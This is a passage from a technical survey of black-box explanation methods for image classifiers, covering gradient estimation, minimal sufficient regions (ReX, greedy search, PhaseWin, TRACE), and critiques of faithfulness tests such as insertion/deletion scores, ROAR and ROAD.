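Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, reached nearly the same estimator from a different starting point, a technique for training networks without backpropagation. Their likelihood-ratio estimator multiplies each score by the negative derivative of the log-density of the noise $z$. With Gaussian noise it becomes

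$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + z_i)\,z_i$$

which is the GEEX estimator without the mirrored copies. They prove that its expected value is the average gradient over the noisy images, and they insert it into existing gradient methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

To reduce the variance, Zhang and colleagues add noise only to a random rectangular block of the image, so the other pixels disturb the estimate less. This benefit assumes that each pixel receives noise in as many copies as before, which takes ten times as many queries if each block covers a tenth of the image. According to their variance formula, blocks bring no advantage when the total number of queries is fixed. They acknowledge that the technique trades computation for performance.

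They tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Here are the results for two of them, in percent, where lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion:

| Method | ResNet-18 deletion | ResNet-18 insertion | ViT-B deletion | ViT-B insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 13.3 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 67.3 |
| Plain gradient, real | 15.7 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 65.2 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
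| Integrated Gradients, real | 11.9 | 62.2 | 15.1 | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, estimated | 10.3 | 64.8 | 14.3 | 72.5 |

All four gradient methods did better with estimated gradients than with real ones, on all four networks and both scores, even though the estimates were not accurate. Their cosine similarity to the real gradient was 7.8% with 1,000 noisy copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Using blocks a tenth of the image's size raised the similarity to 38.5%.

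Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the gradient and so improves the map. This is plausible, and it would also explain part of the low similarity, since they compared a smoothed gradient with an unsmoothed one. Either way, good deletion and insertion scores don't show that the estimate matches the gradient.

The comparison with RISE isn't on equal terms either. RISE used 8,000 queries. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps, and with 1,000 noisy copies at each step, a straightforward implementation would need 50,000 queries per image, plus any extra queries for the blocks.

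### When the model returns only words

Zhang and colleagues also tried to explain models that return no scores. For a classifier that returns only a label, they use the label's distance from the correct one in WordNet, a database that links related words, as the score. At the largest distortion they allowed, their attack using this score misled Google's Vision service on 41 of 50 images within 10,000 queries per image, compared with 32 for the next best attack. However, if the noise never changes the label, the estimated gradient is zero and can't explain the decision.

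They then applied the method to GPT-Vision, a closed OpenAI model that gives text answers to questions about images. For simple classification, they asked the model to complete a sentence with a category and again measured the distance in WordNet. For open questions, they used a second, open-source model to turn GPT-Vision's answer and the correct answer into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were.

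In one example, GPT-Vision wrongly picked the left of two cars as the slower one, and the map highlighted that car. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can't understand speed from the image well. The map doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows which pixels affected the similarity between two pieces of text, as judged by a different model. A system that understood speed but misjudged these two cars could produce the same map. When the researchers asked why a picture of a house might be called a church, the map highlighted part of the sky, which they interpreted as standing in for the top of a church. The researchers show only a few selected pictures, and they didn't test whether changing the highlighted areas would change the answer.

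### What an estimate inherits

Even a perfect estimate of the raw gradient would often make a poor map. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the exact gradient scored 0.556 in the pointing game, while SmoothGrad scored 0.789. The exact gradient's map also changed about twice as much as SmoothGrad's when the image changed slightly. Estimating the gradient with fairly wide noise avoids some of this instability because the estimator also smooths the classifier. But it adds much more sampling noise than SmoothGrad does, because each exact gradient that SmoothGrad averages covers all the pixels at once.

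Like the real gradient, an estimated gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the function is locally flat. The function from the beginning, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, has a real gradient of zero at $x = 2$. The estimated gradient there converges to about 0.0004 with $\sigma = 0.3$ and to 0.16 with $\sigma = 1$, because more noisy copies reach the slope when the noise is wider. Cai and Wunder also found that wider noise helped slightly, but they warn that it can push pixel values outside their normal range.

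The path method fixes this problem but, like Integrated Gradients, assigns zero attribution to pixels that equal their baseline value, even if the classifier relies on them.

### Successors

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) estimates gradients in a substitute space rather than over the pixels, so it can be used for text and tables as well as images. It produces unbiased estimates of Shapley values.

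The toy classifier shows how gradients along a path can give Shapley values. Suppose each region is visible with probability $q$. Raising A's probability increases the average cow score at a rate of $0.6q$, because A matters only when B is visible. Averaged over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1, this rate is 0.3, which is A's Shapley value. For "sheep", the rate for C is $0.7(1 - q)$. This rate averages 0.35 along the path, even though it is zero at the full image, where occluding C does not change the score.

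FreeMCG, another 2025 method, addresses the unnatural noisy images. According to *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, it approximates the gradient from outputs alone and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restrict that gradient to realistic changes. The explanation may therefore miss evidence that the diffusion model excludes as unrealistic, such as a watermark or a scanner artefact, which a safety assessor would especially want to find.

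## How is a small region that decides the class found?

The methods so far give every region or pixel a score. Someone checking a decision may instead want to know which part of the picture is enough, by itself, to make the classifier choose "cow". The answer is a set of regions, and anyone can easily check it by hiding the rest of the picture and querying the classifier once. Finding a small set is harder, because there are too many possible sets to try them all.

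### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A set of regions is sufficient for a class if the classifier still outputs that class when we hide everything else. It is necessary if hiding only that set makes the classifier stop outputting the class. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary. In each case we want a minimal set, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same definition.

In the toy classifier, suppose that a class counts as chosen when its score is at least 0.5.

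| Class | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets | Minimal complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | {A, B} | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Sheep | {C} and {D} | {C, D} | {C, D} |

A and B together give a cow score of 0.7, and no set that lacks either of them scores more than 0.3, so hiding one of them is enough to lose "cow". C or D alone gives a sheep score of 0.8, so we have to hide both to lose "sheep".

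*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) bases these definitions on actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event. Its causal model has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. One more variable is 1 if the label is the same as for the full image. The definitions cover only the class the network ranked first, so they need no scores. The threshold of 0.5 in the toy example extends the idea to any target class but requires scores.

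A sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the picture becomes visible. With only A and B visible, the toy label is "cow", by 0.7 to 0.1. If we also show D, the sheep score rises to 0.8 and the label changes to "sheep". Kelly and Chockler found the same behaviour in ResNet50. It labelled one full photograph "ladybug", and a small part of the photograph was enough for that label. Showing a few more pixels along with that part (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changed the label to "adolescent newt".

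They therefore define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which has to keep the label whatever else is visible. For the toy label "cow", that set is {A, B, C}, because C raises the cow score to 0.9 and D can no longer overturn it. (One of their lemmas states that a strict set always fits inside an ordinary sufficient set. The toy example shows that the inclusion should run the other way.)

Kelly and Chockler also prove that recognising these minimal sets is co-NP-complete. No known method can do it quickly in every case, so practical tools have to approximate the sets.

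### ReX: rank the pixels, then add them

ReX, a tool by Chockler, Kelly and others, first estimates each image region's responsibility for the label. A region's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other regions we must hide before hiding this one changes the label.

In the toy example, hiding either A or B is enough to lose "cow", so $k = 0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. C and D have none, because hiding them never moves the cow score across 0.5. For "sheep", hiding C changes nothing until D is also hidden, so C and D each get 1/2, whereas occlusion gave both zero.

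On a real image, an exact calculation would take far too many queries. ReX cuts the image into a few random pieces, tests which combinations keep the label, and cuts the responsible pieces into smaller ones. It repeats this with new random cuts and combines the results into a ranking of pixels. Kelly and Chockler used 20 repetitions. They then extract the sets:

1. Start with two images, one completely hidden and one completely visible.
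2. Go through the pixels from the most to the least responsible. Reveal each one in the hidden image and hide it in the visible one.
3. When the first image gets the original label, its visible pixels are a sufficient set.
4. Continue until the second image has lost the label and the first has reached a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the original confidence. The visible pixels are now a "$\delta$-complete" set.

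This procedure only adds pixels, so the sets may include some that are not needed. It also checks only two images per step, so a set might not keep the label when other parts of the picture are visible.

The sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average across three networks and three datasets. Kelly and Chockler also ran the extraction on pixel rankings from other methods. The average was 14% with LIME's ranking. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it was about 5% for ResNet50 but 61% for Swin, a transformer. ReX took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 on Swin.

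A classifier can give a sufficient set the right label with very little confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence for the sufficient set was only 0.04. For a larger, complete set, it was 0.757, higher than for the full image. ReX then had to add pixels that lowered the confidence to match the original, by which point the set covered 82% of the photograph. On average, matching the original confidence required about 53% of the image.

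Kelly and Chockler call these extra pixels adjustment pixels. In the toy classifier, A and B decide the class "cow" with a score of 0.7, and C serves as the adjustment that raises the score to the original 0.9.

The label a classifier gives after the complete set is hidden can also be informative. In a picture of a colobus monkey, the complete set was mainly the muzzle. With that set hidden, ResNet50 labelled the picture "guenon", another monkey. This suggests that the rest of the picture was enough to identify a monkey, and that the muzzle determined which kind.

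### Searching with gradients, and without

Earlier methods found such regions by gradually adjusting a mask. Meaningful Perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's method from 2017, looks for a small area whose removal lowers the target score, which makes it a search for necessary evidence. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi followed it with Extremal Perturbations, which looks for sufficient evidence. It fixes the visible share $a$ of the image and finds the smooth mask with the highest target score:

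$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\,:\,\text{area}(m) = a} S_c(x \odot m)$$

The explanation is the mask for the smallest area $a$ at which the score passes a threshold. Fixing the area removes the older method's awkward choice of how to balance mask size against score.

Both methods score a mask by the classifier's output, as a query-only method would, but they use gradients to improve the mask. Their successors do too. SEAMS, introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), adjusts its mask over 2,000 steps to keep the chosen output the same, whereas Extremal Perturbations aims to make that output as high as possible. SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the image, so that the mask doesn't depend on colours and textures that blurring alone would leave in place. Trędowicz and colleagues found that different networks often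 needed different parts of the same image.

An explainer without gradients could estimate them by testing one mask cell at a time, but even a mask of 7 by 7 cells would take about 50 queries per step, or 100,000 for 2,000 steps.

Evolutionary search can look for the region using only queries to the classifier. It starts with a set of random masks, scores each by querying the classifier on the masked image, and keeps the best. It then combines and slightly alters these to make the next set, and repeats. The search works even if the score changes in jumps, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best mask.

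### Greedy search

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler search in 2024. It starts with every region hidden, tries revealing each one in turn, and keeps the one that raises the score most. It then repeats this with the remaining regions until all are ranked. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries.

Greedy search can choose a poor order because it judges each region by its immediate effect. In the toy classifier, showing A, B or D alone leaves the cow score at 0.1, while showing C raises it to 0.3, so the search takes C first. Whichever region it adds next, the score stays at 0.3, although A and B together would have scored 0.7. If it breaks this tie by choosing D, it can end up with the order C, D, A, B, which has an insertion score of 0.35 instead of the best possible 0.55.

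In practice, greedy search uses a two-sided score that also measures what happens when we hide the set. If $G(S)$ is the target score with only the regions in $S$ visible, and $U$ is the set of all regions, it is

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(U) - G(U \setminus S)$$

This solves the toy problem. A and B each score 0.7, because hiding either one lowers the cow score by 0.6, while C scores 0.5 and D 0.1. The search takes A first and then B. But the fix depends on there being only one cow. Suppose a second cow fills two more regions, E and F, and either pair, A and B or E and F, is enough to add the 0.6. Then neither showing A alone nor hiding it changes the score, so the search takes C first again.

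The two-sided score can require two queries per test, one with the regions visible and one with them hidden. In one experiment with 64 regions, greedy search needed about 4,130 queries.

Researchers have often justified greedy search by diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more of the image is already visible. If a score never falls when we add a region and always has diminishing returns, greedy search is certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a given number of regions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that this argument fails for the two-sided score. Diminishing returns would require, for any two sets $S$ and $T$,

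$$F(S) + F(T) \ge F(S \cup T) + F(S \cap T)$$

But the definition of $F$ implies that $F(S) + F(U \setminus S) = 2G(U)$ for every $S$. If we write the inequality for the complements of $S$ and $T$ and substitute this identity, we get the same inequality in the opposite direction. Both can hold only if the two sides are always equal. Every region would then add a fixed amount whatever else was visible, and no search would be needed. So the justification for greedy search has to come from experiments.

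### PhaseWin: fewer repeated tests

Much of greedy search's effort goes into retesting regions that were never promising. PhaseWin reduces this by working in phases:

1. Test every remaining region once and accept the one with the largest gain. That gain becomes the standard for the phase.
2. Put the regions whose gains were close to the standard on a shortlist. Discard the weakest and leave the rest for the next phase.
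3. Retest only the best few on the shortlist, usually from a window of 16, and accept or postpone each one.
4. When a retested gain falls too far below the standard, start a new phase.

On an object-detection task, increasing the number of regions from 50 to 100 raised PhaseWin's average from 537 to 1,193 queries, while greedy search's count rose from 2,549 to 10,100. Gu and colleagues also prove that PhaseWin does nearly as well as greedy search would under diminishing returns, if regions fall into blocks and the first visible region in a block provides most of that block's gain. This is less reassuring given the identity above, which implies that if every block has at least two regions, the supposedly minor gains from later regions must add up to at least as much as the gains from first regions over the whole image.

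The tests used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, with about 50 regions each. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a transformer, and IGOS++ is a white-box method that optimises a mask.

| Method | CLIP ViT insertion | CLIP ViT deletion | ResNet-101 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.364 | white-box |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.335 | white-box |
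| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.354 | white-box |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.223 | 1,536 |
| Greedy | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.793 | 0.145 | about 1,740 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.767 | 0.156 | about 890 |

The search methods did much better than the other methods, including Grad-ECLIP, a white-box method designed for CLIP transformers. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.649 on insertion and 0.279 on deletion. Averaged over these two networks and a third, PhaseWin kept about 95% of greedy search's insertion score with about half the queries.

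It did worse on photographs that the networks had misclassified. With the true class as the target, its insertion score was only 87% of greedy search's.

PhaseWin's losses to greedy search were also uneven, with 13% of the images across all the classification tests accounting for more than half of the gap. Gu and colleagues attribute this to images that were divided into regions too finely, which split up the evidence. In three such examples, using fewer, larger regions closed most of the gap. They also report that the two methods are within 2 percentage points of each other when the extreme cases are excluded, but an assessor with a single image can't tell whether it is an extreme case without running both searches.

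### CoPAIR and TRACE: a better start

In a later paper, Gu and colleagues try to avoid bad first choices by finding several good regions together. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks the remaining regions.

**CoPAIR** tests pairs. For an image with 64 regions, it works like this:

1. Merge neighbouring regions into 16 larger groups and query each group alone.
2. Keep the best 14 groups and query all 91 pairs of them.
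3. Choose the best pair, unless a single group does almost as well. If the choice still scores below 0.1, add a third group.
4. Rank the small regions inside the chosen groups. Keep the shortest list that reaches 80% of their combined score and release the others.

If we treat the toy regions as groups, this finds {A, B} at once, because every other pair has a cow score of at most 0.3. It could still miss evidence that needs three or more groups together.

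**TRACE** works with the small regions directly and looks for the best set of exactly $k$ regions, usually 8. There are 4.4 billion such sets among 64 regions, and TRACE tries up to 160 of them, in five rounds of 32. Like evolutionary search, it learns from its best attempts. Each region $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, which starts at zero. To draw a set, TRACE adds a random number to every weight and takes the $k$ largest. After each round, it finds the share $\hat p_i$ of the seven best sets that contain region $i$, and updates the weight:

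$$\tilde p_i = 0.95\,\hat p_i + 0.05\,\frac{k}{|U|}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta_i + 0.7\,\log\frac{\tilde p_i}{1-\tilde p_i}$$

After the first round, a region that appeared in six of the seven best sets has a weight of about 1.1, while one that appeared in none has a weight of about −3.5. At each pick in the next round, TRACE is about 100 times as likely to choose the first region as the second. This may concentrate the queries too quickly, because a region that makes no difference alone has a 39% chance of appearing in none of the seven best sets, even if it belongs to the best combination.

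Here are the results for correctly classified photographs on two other networks. CLIP RN101 is a convolutional version of CLIP.

| Search | CLIP RN101 insertion | CLIP RN101 deletion | ResNet-101 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 0.050 | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750–1,790 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 0.078 | 0.815 | 0.163 | 1,490–1,670 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 0.075 | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520–1,760 |
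| Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,390–3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,580–3,730 |

The plain gradient scored 0.339 on insertion and 0.210 on deletion for CLIP RN101, and 0.466 and 0.375 for ResNet-101. On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting greedy search with TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. Starting from eight random regions did worse than plain greedy search on a sample of 100 photographs, so the careful choice of regions mattered.

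CoPAIR gave PhaseWin about the same insertion score as plain greedy search on CLIP RN101, with PhaseWin using less than half as many queries. This is the most useful result in the table for someone who can make only a limited number of queries.

However, deletion got worse in every case, across both networks, both starting methods and both kinds of search, and also for misclassified photographs. On CLIP RN101, starting greedy search with TRACE or CoPAIR raised the deletion score by more than half. Deletion probably got worse because both methods choose their first regions by the score when those regions are visible, and never check what happens when they are hidden. For these two networks, Gu and colleagues' claim of a new state of the art in faithfulness holds only on the measures they emphasise, such as insertion.

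TRACE can also return its set of $k$ regions as the whole explanation, without ranking anything else. Gu and colleagues tested this only on models that answer questions about images. When two such models were shown only TRACE's regions, they correctly answered 94% and 96% of the questions they had previously got wrong. However, the search selected regions that favoured the right answer, so it had to be given that answer in advance.

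### What a minimal set leaves out

An image can have several minimal sets, so finding one does not rule out others. A search for "sheep" in the toy image may return {C}, and its user might wrongly conclude that D played no part. This matters if C is the animal and D is a watermark. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* therefore searches for several explanations of the same image. With TRACE, increasing $k$ does not simply add regions to the smaller set. On average, only 43% of the four highest-ranked regions in the set found with $k=6$ were also in the set found with $k=4$.

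Minimal sufficient sets also leave out evidence against the class, since showing it would only lower the score. In the tests on misclassified photographs, when the target was the true class, its probability for the full image was below 50%, but for CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search found combinations of regions that raised it to 74% on average. Some of these combinations may have worked by hiding a distracting object, and others because a partly hidden image is unlike the network's training images. A sufficient set can therefore exist even for a class the classifier rejected, so it does not explain the decision unless we also check how the rest of the image affects the score.

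### Should the insertion score judge a method that maximises it?

Greedy search chooses each region partly by how far it raises the target score, which is also what the insertion score measures. RISE, HSIC and the gradient methods were not built to maximise the insertion score. Gu and colleagues acknowledge in the PhaseWin paper that greedy search is closely aligned with the test. Greedy search's large lead therefore shows that the search works, but not that its ranking describes the classifier better in other respects. The same objection applies to ReX's small sufficient sets, because ReX ranks pixels by testing which parts keep the label.

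The PhaseWin experiments include one measure that the search does not maximise, μ-fidelity, which tests how well a map predicts the fall in score when random parts of the image are hidden. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the plain gradient scored 0.188, greedy search 0.174, PhaseWin 0.172, HSIC 0.160 and RISE 0.151. The search methods still scored higher than the random-mask methods but, despite their lead on insertion, lower than the gradient, which had one of the worst insertion scores. The differences are small, so this is weak evidence for gradients, though it is better evidence that insertion scores exaggerate the advantage of searching.

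The insertion score still fairly compares two searches that try to maximise it with the same number of queries. To compare a search with a heat map, an assessor should change something the search could have exploited, for example by filling the hidden regions with a blurred copy of the image if the search filled them with black.

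## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the classifier?

Using a different baseline stops a search from being graded on the same kind of image it was tuned on, but we still don't know which baseline gives the right grade. Unlike the toy classifier, a trained network has no formula against which we can check a map. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the network would not need to estimate it.

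Most tests of faithfulness hide part of the image and record the score, as the query-only methods do. Gu and colleagues argue that mask-based methods are closer to faithful than pure gradients because they measure what the network does when evidence is removed. The main objection is that the network was never trained on images with holes, so the score may change because of the holes themselves.

### How classifiers react to masked images

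Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information, so the original network must have failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.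 Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with the picture. The researchers reached similar conclusions with other patch sizes, with superpixels and with other baselines.

RISE and LIME typically hide about half the image, which is well past that point. This matters less if every mask lowers the target score by a similar amount, because the methods compare masks with each other and the shared drop cancels out. The drop does not cancel out if some masks lower the score more than others because their pattern looks like another class, such as a crossword puzzle.

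Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for a ResNet-50 with eight different baseline colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed barely more than random ones would. The researchers then hid the top regions of four maps: the ResNet's own, one from a ResNet trained with a different random seed, one from a transformer, and a random one. Hiding the regions from any of the four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so this test could not distinguish the ResNet's own map from a random one.

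A transformer can avoid this problem by leaving out some of its image patches, called tokens. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens instead of blacking out pixels, following the transformer's own LIME map changed its predictions fastest, following the map from its twin with another seed came second, and following the random map had little effect. But an outsider who can only submit images can't drop tokens.

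### The baseline changes both the map and its grade

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, measured how much of an image a ResNet-50 needs to keep its label with at least 90% of its original confidence. They ranked pixels with three methods, used ReX's procedure to extract a region from each ranking, and tried four constant baselines. The table gives the average size of the region as a share of the image.

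| Ranking from | Zero | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 11.0% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 20.3% |
| LIME | 13.7% | 16.5% | 38.2% | 26.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 27.5% | 34.2% | 51.4% | 46.4% |

Grad-CAM computes its map from the whole image, so the baseline can't have changed its ranking. The region still almost doubled in size, only because the extraction step tests masked images. With ReX and LIME, the baseline also affects the ranking.

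In a photograph of an ibex, none of the regions found with constant baselines contained any part of the animal, although the network labelled every one "ibex". Each region was sufficient for the label only with its particular baseline.

The choice of baseline can also reverse which map scores better, even for a linear model. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (0.1, 0.9). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 0.3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so a deletion test with a black baseline favors a map that ranks $x_2$ first. If we instead darken each pixel by 0.1, the drops are 0.3 and 0.1, and the test favors a map that ranks $x_1$ first. Neither test is wrong, because the first measures each pixel's contribution compared with black and the second measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

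Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this. For a linear model, RISE, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input get the best possible deletion score with a zero baseline. If the test adds random noise to the pixels, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. (The noise in their statement is always positive, which would raise the score for pixels with positive weights, so the result seems to need noise of the opposite sign.)

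They also graded more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 baselines. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing the baseline that suits it. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a worrying reason: about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, as measured by the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, and the methods that move away from it in the fewest steps score best. For deletion, most of the score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data in that representation.

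Elisha and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results followed the same trends with black, blurred and noisy baselines. They compared only white-box methods, using their own contrastive measures. Query-only methods have a baseline built in, so a test with the same baseline may favour them. This could be one reason the two studies differ.

Some researchers average over several baselines, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. This makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide that the methods rank differently under different baselines. Reporting the results for each baseline separately is more informative.

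### Can a better filling solve the problem?

After part of an image is removed, the hole can be filled with something realistic to keep the image natural. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the existing baselines, which are ways of filling the hole. The more information a baseline removed, the less the image resembled those the network was trained on.

An image generator can fill in hidden regions more naturally. *GANMEX* (2020) used generated images as baselines for explaining one class against another, and they did better than a zero baseline in a test that retrains the classifier. But the generator may put back the evidence we were trying to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we hide the snow, the generator paints more snow, and if we hide the dog, it paints snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for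 "husky". A safety assessor checking whether the classifier relies on the background would therefore get the wrong answer.

One proposed baseline is a blank image made for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the values entering the network's last layer are all zero. This gave a better trade-off than the standard baselines. Making the image requires access to the network's internals, although an operator could do this privately and give the image to assessors.

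An assessor can partly check a baseline by submitting a picture that contains nothing else. Picard and colleagues found that the network confidently assigned a class to most of the baselines they tested. If an all-grey picture gets a high score for the target class, grey is a poor baseline for explaining that class.

### Retraining the classifier: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach and made the network familiar with the holes. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

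1. Compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster when those pixels are removed than when random ones are. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three datasets, using 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random selection, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random selection.

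However, ROAR tests a map on new networks rather than on the classifier it explains, and these networks can learn to use other evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises trains only by a watermark, and a map correctly highlights the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, the new networks learn to recognise the train itself, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network used in the test differs from the one explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant evidence is removed.

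The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on masks alone, without any image content, and it classified CIFAR-10 pictures with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. If a map outlines a horse precisely, removing those pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, and the retrained network can identify the class from that shape.

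They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Write $I(a;b)$ for the information that $a$ and $b$ share, $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The other two terms are the information that the mask gives away. If a constant colour fills the removed pixels, the mask can be read off the image, so the last term is zero and the test result includes everything the mask leaks.

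### Filling in from the neighbours: ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together.

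They used this filling to grade eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, and checked whether removing the most important pixels first ranks the methods in the same order as removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant colour and 0.58 with the new filling. Retraining the classifier also became unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Grading one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

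A correlation of 0.58 still leaves a good deal of disagreement, and a test can give consistent results that are wrong. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished map improves the score of almost any map. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small.

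This is probably because removing a compact region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, although neither choice depended on the classifier. The same effect may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects. RISE and Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by design, so they should have to beat an equally smooth random map.

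### Hiding parts of the network instead

Activation-Deactivation, the method of Chanchal and colleagues, needs no baseline because it leaves the image unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that process the hidden region. Their version for convolutional networks passes the mask through the layers along with the image. At each layer, it calculates what fraction of the inputs to each cell is visible and sets the cell to zero if none are visible. When nothing is hidden, the network gives its usual output.

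Activation-Deactivation was tested on three networks and three datasets, with 150 images from each dataset. To measure robustness, each sufficient region was pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to see how often the classifier kept the label. Regions found with Activation-Deactivation were on average 30% to 40% more robust than those found by other methods. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, the classifier kept the label only about 20% of the time at the strictest confidence setting.

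The regions were also larger, which may account for some of this. They covered 15.9% of the image with ReX's ranking on a RegNet, compared with 6.3% to 10.2% for the four constant baselines. Chanchal and colleagues dismiss a rival method's good results on another measure because that method's regions were so large, and the same objection applies here, though less strongly. Some information also leaks, because a cell on the border of the hidden region mixes visible and hidden pixels. A network with many cells forced to zero may also be in an unfamiliar state, even if its input is a normal photograph.

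The method requires more than query access because it has to modify the network, and so far it works only on convolutional networks. An operator could build it into the interface by accepting a mask with each image, and an assessor could then use it without seeing the weights.

### Random weights and planted evidence

Some tests judge a map without using the fall in score. Picard and colleagues describe one that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it must come from the image, for example from its edges, and can't explain what the network learned. A second version trains a network on random labels.

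These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them proves little, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. An outsider can't randomise the weights, but can run a similar test on a method such as RISE or LIME by shuffling the recorded scores among the masks and computing the map again. Any pattern that remains after shuffling comes from the masks or the regions. The test needs no more queries, and repeating the shuffle a hundred times shows how high a region's value can get by chance.

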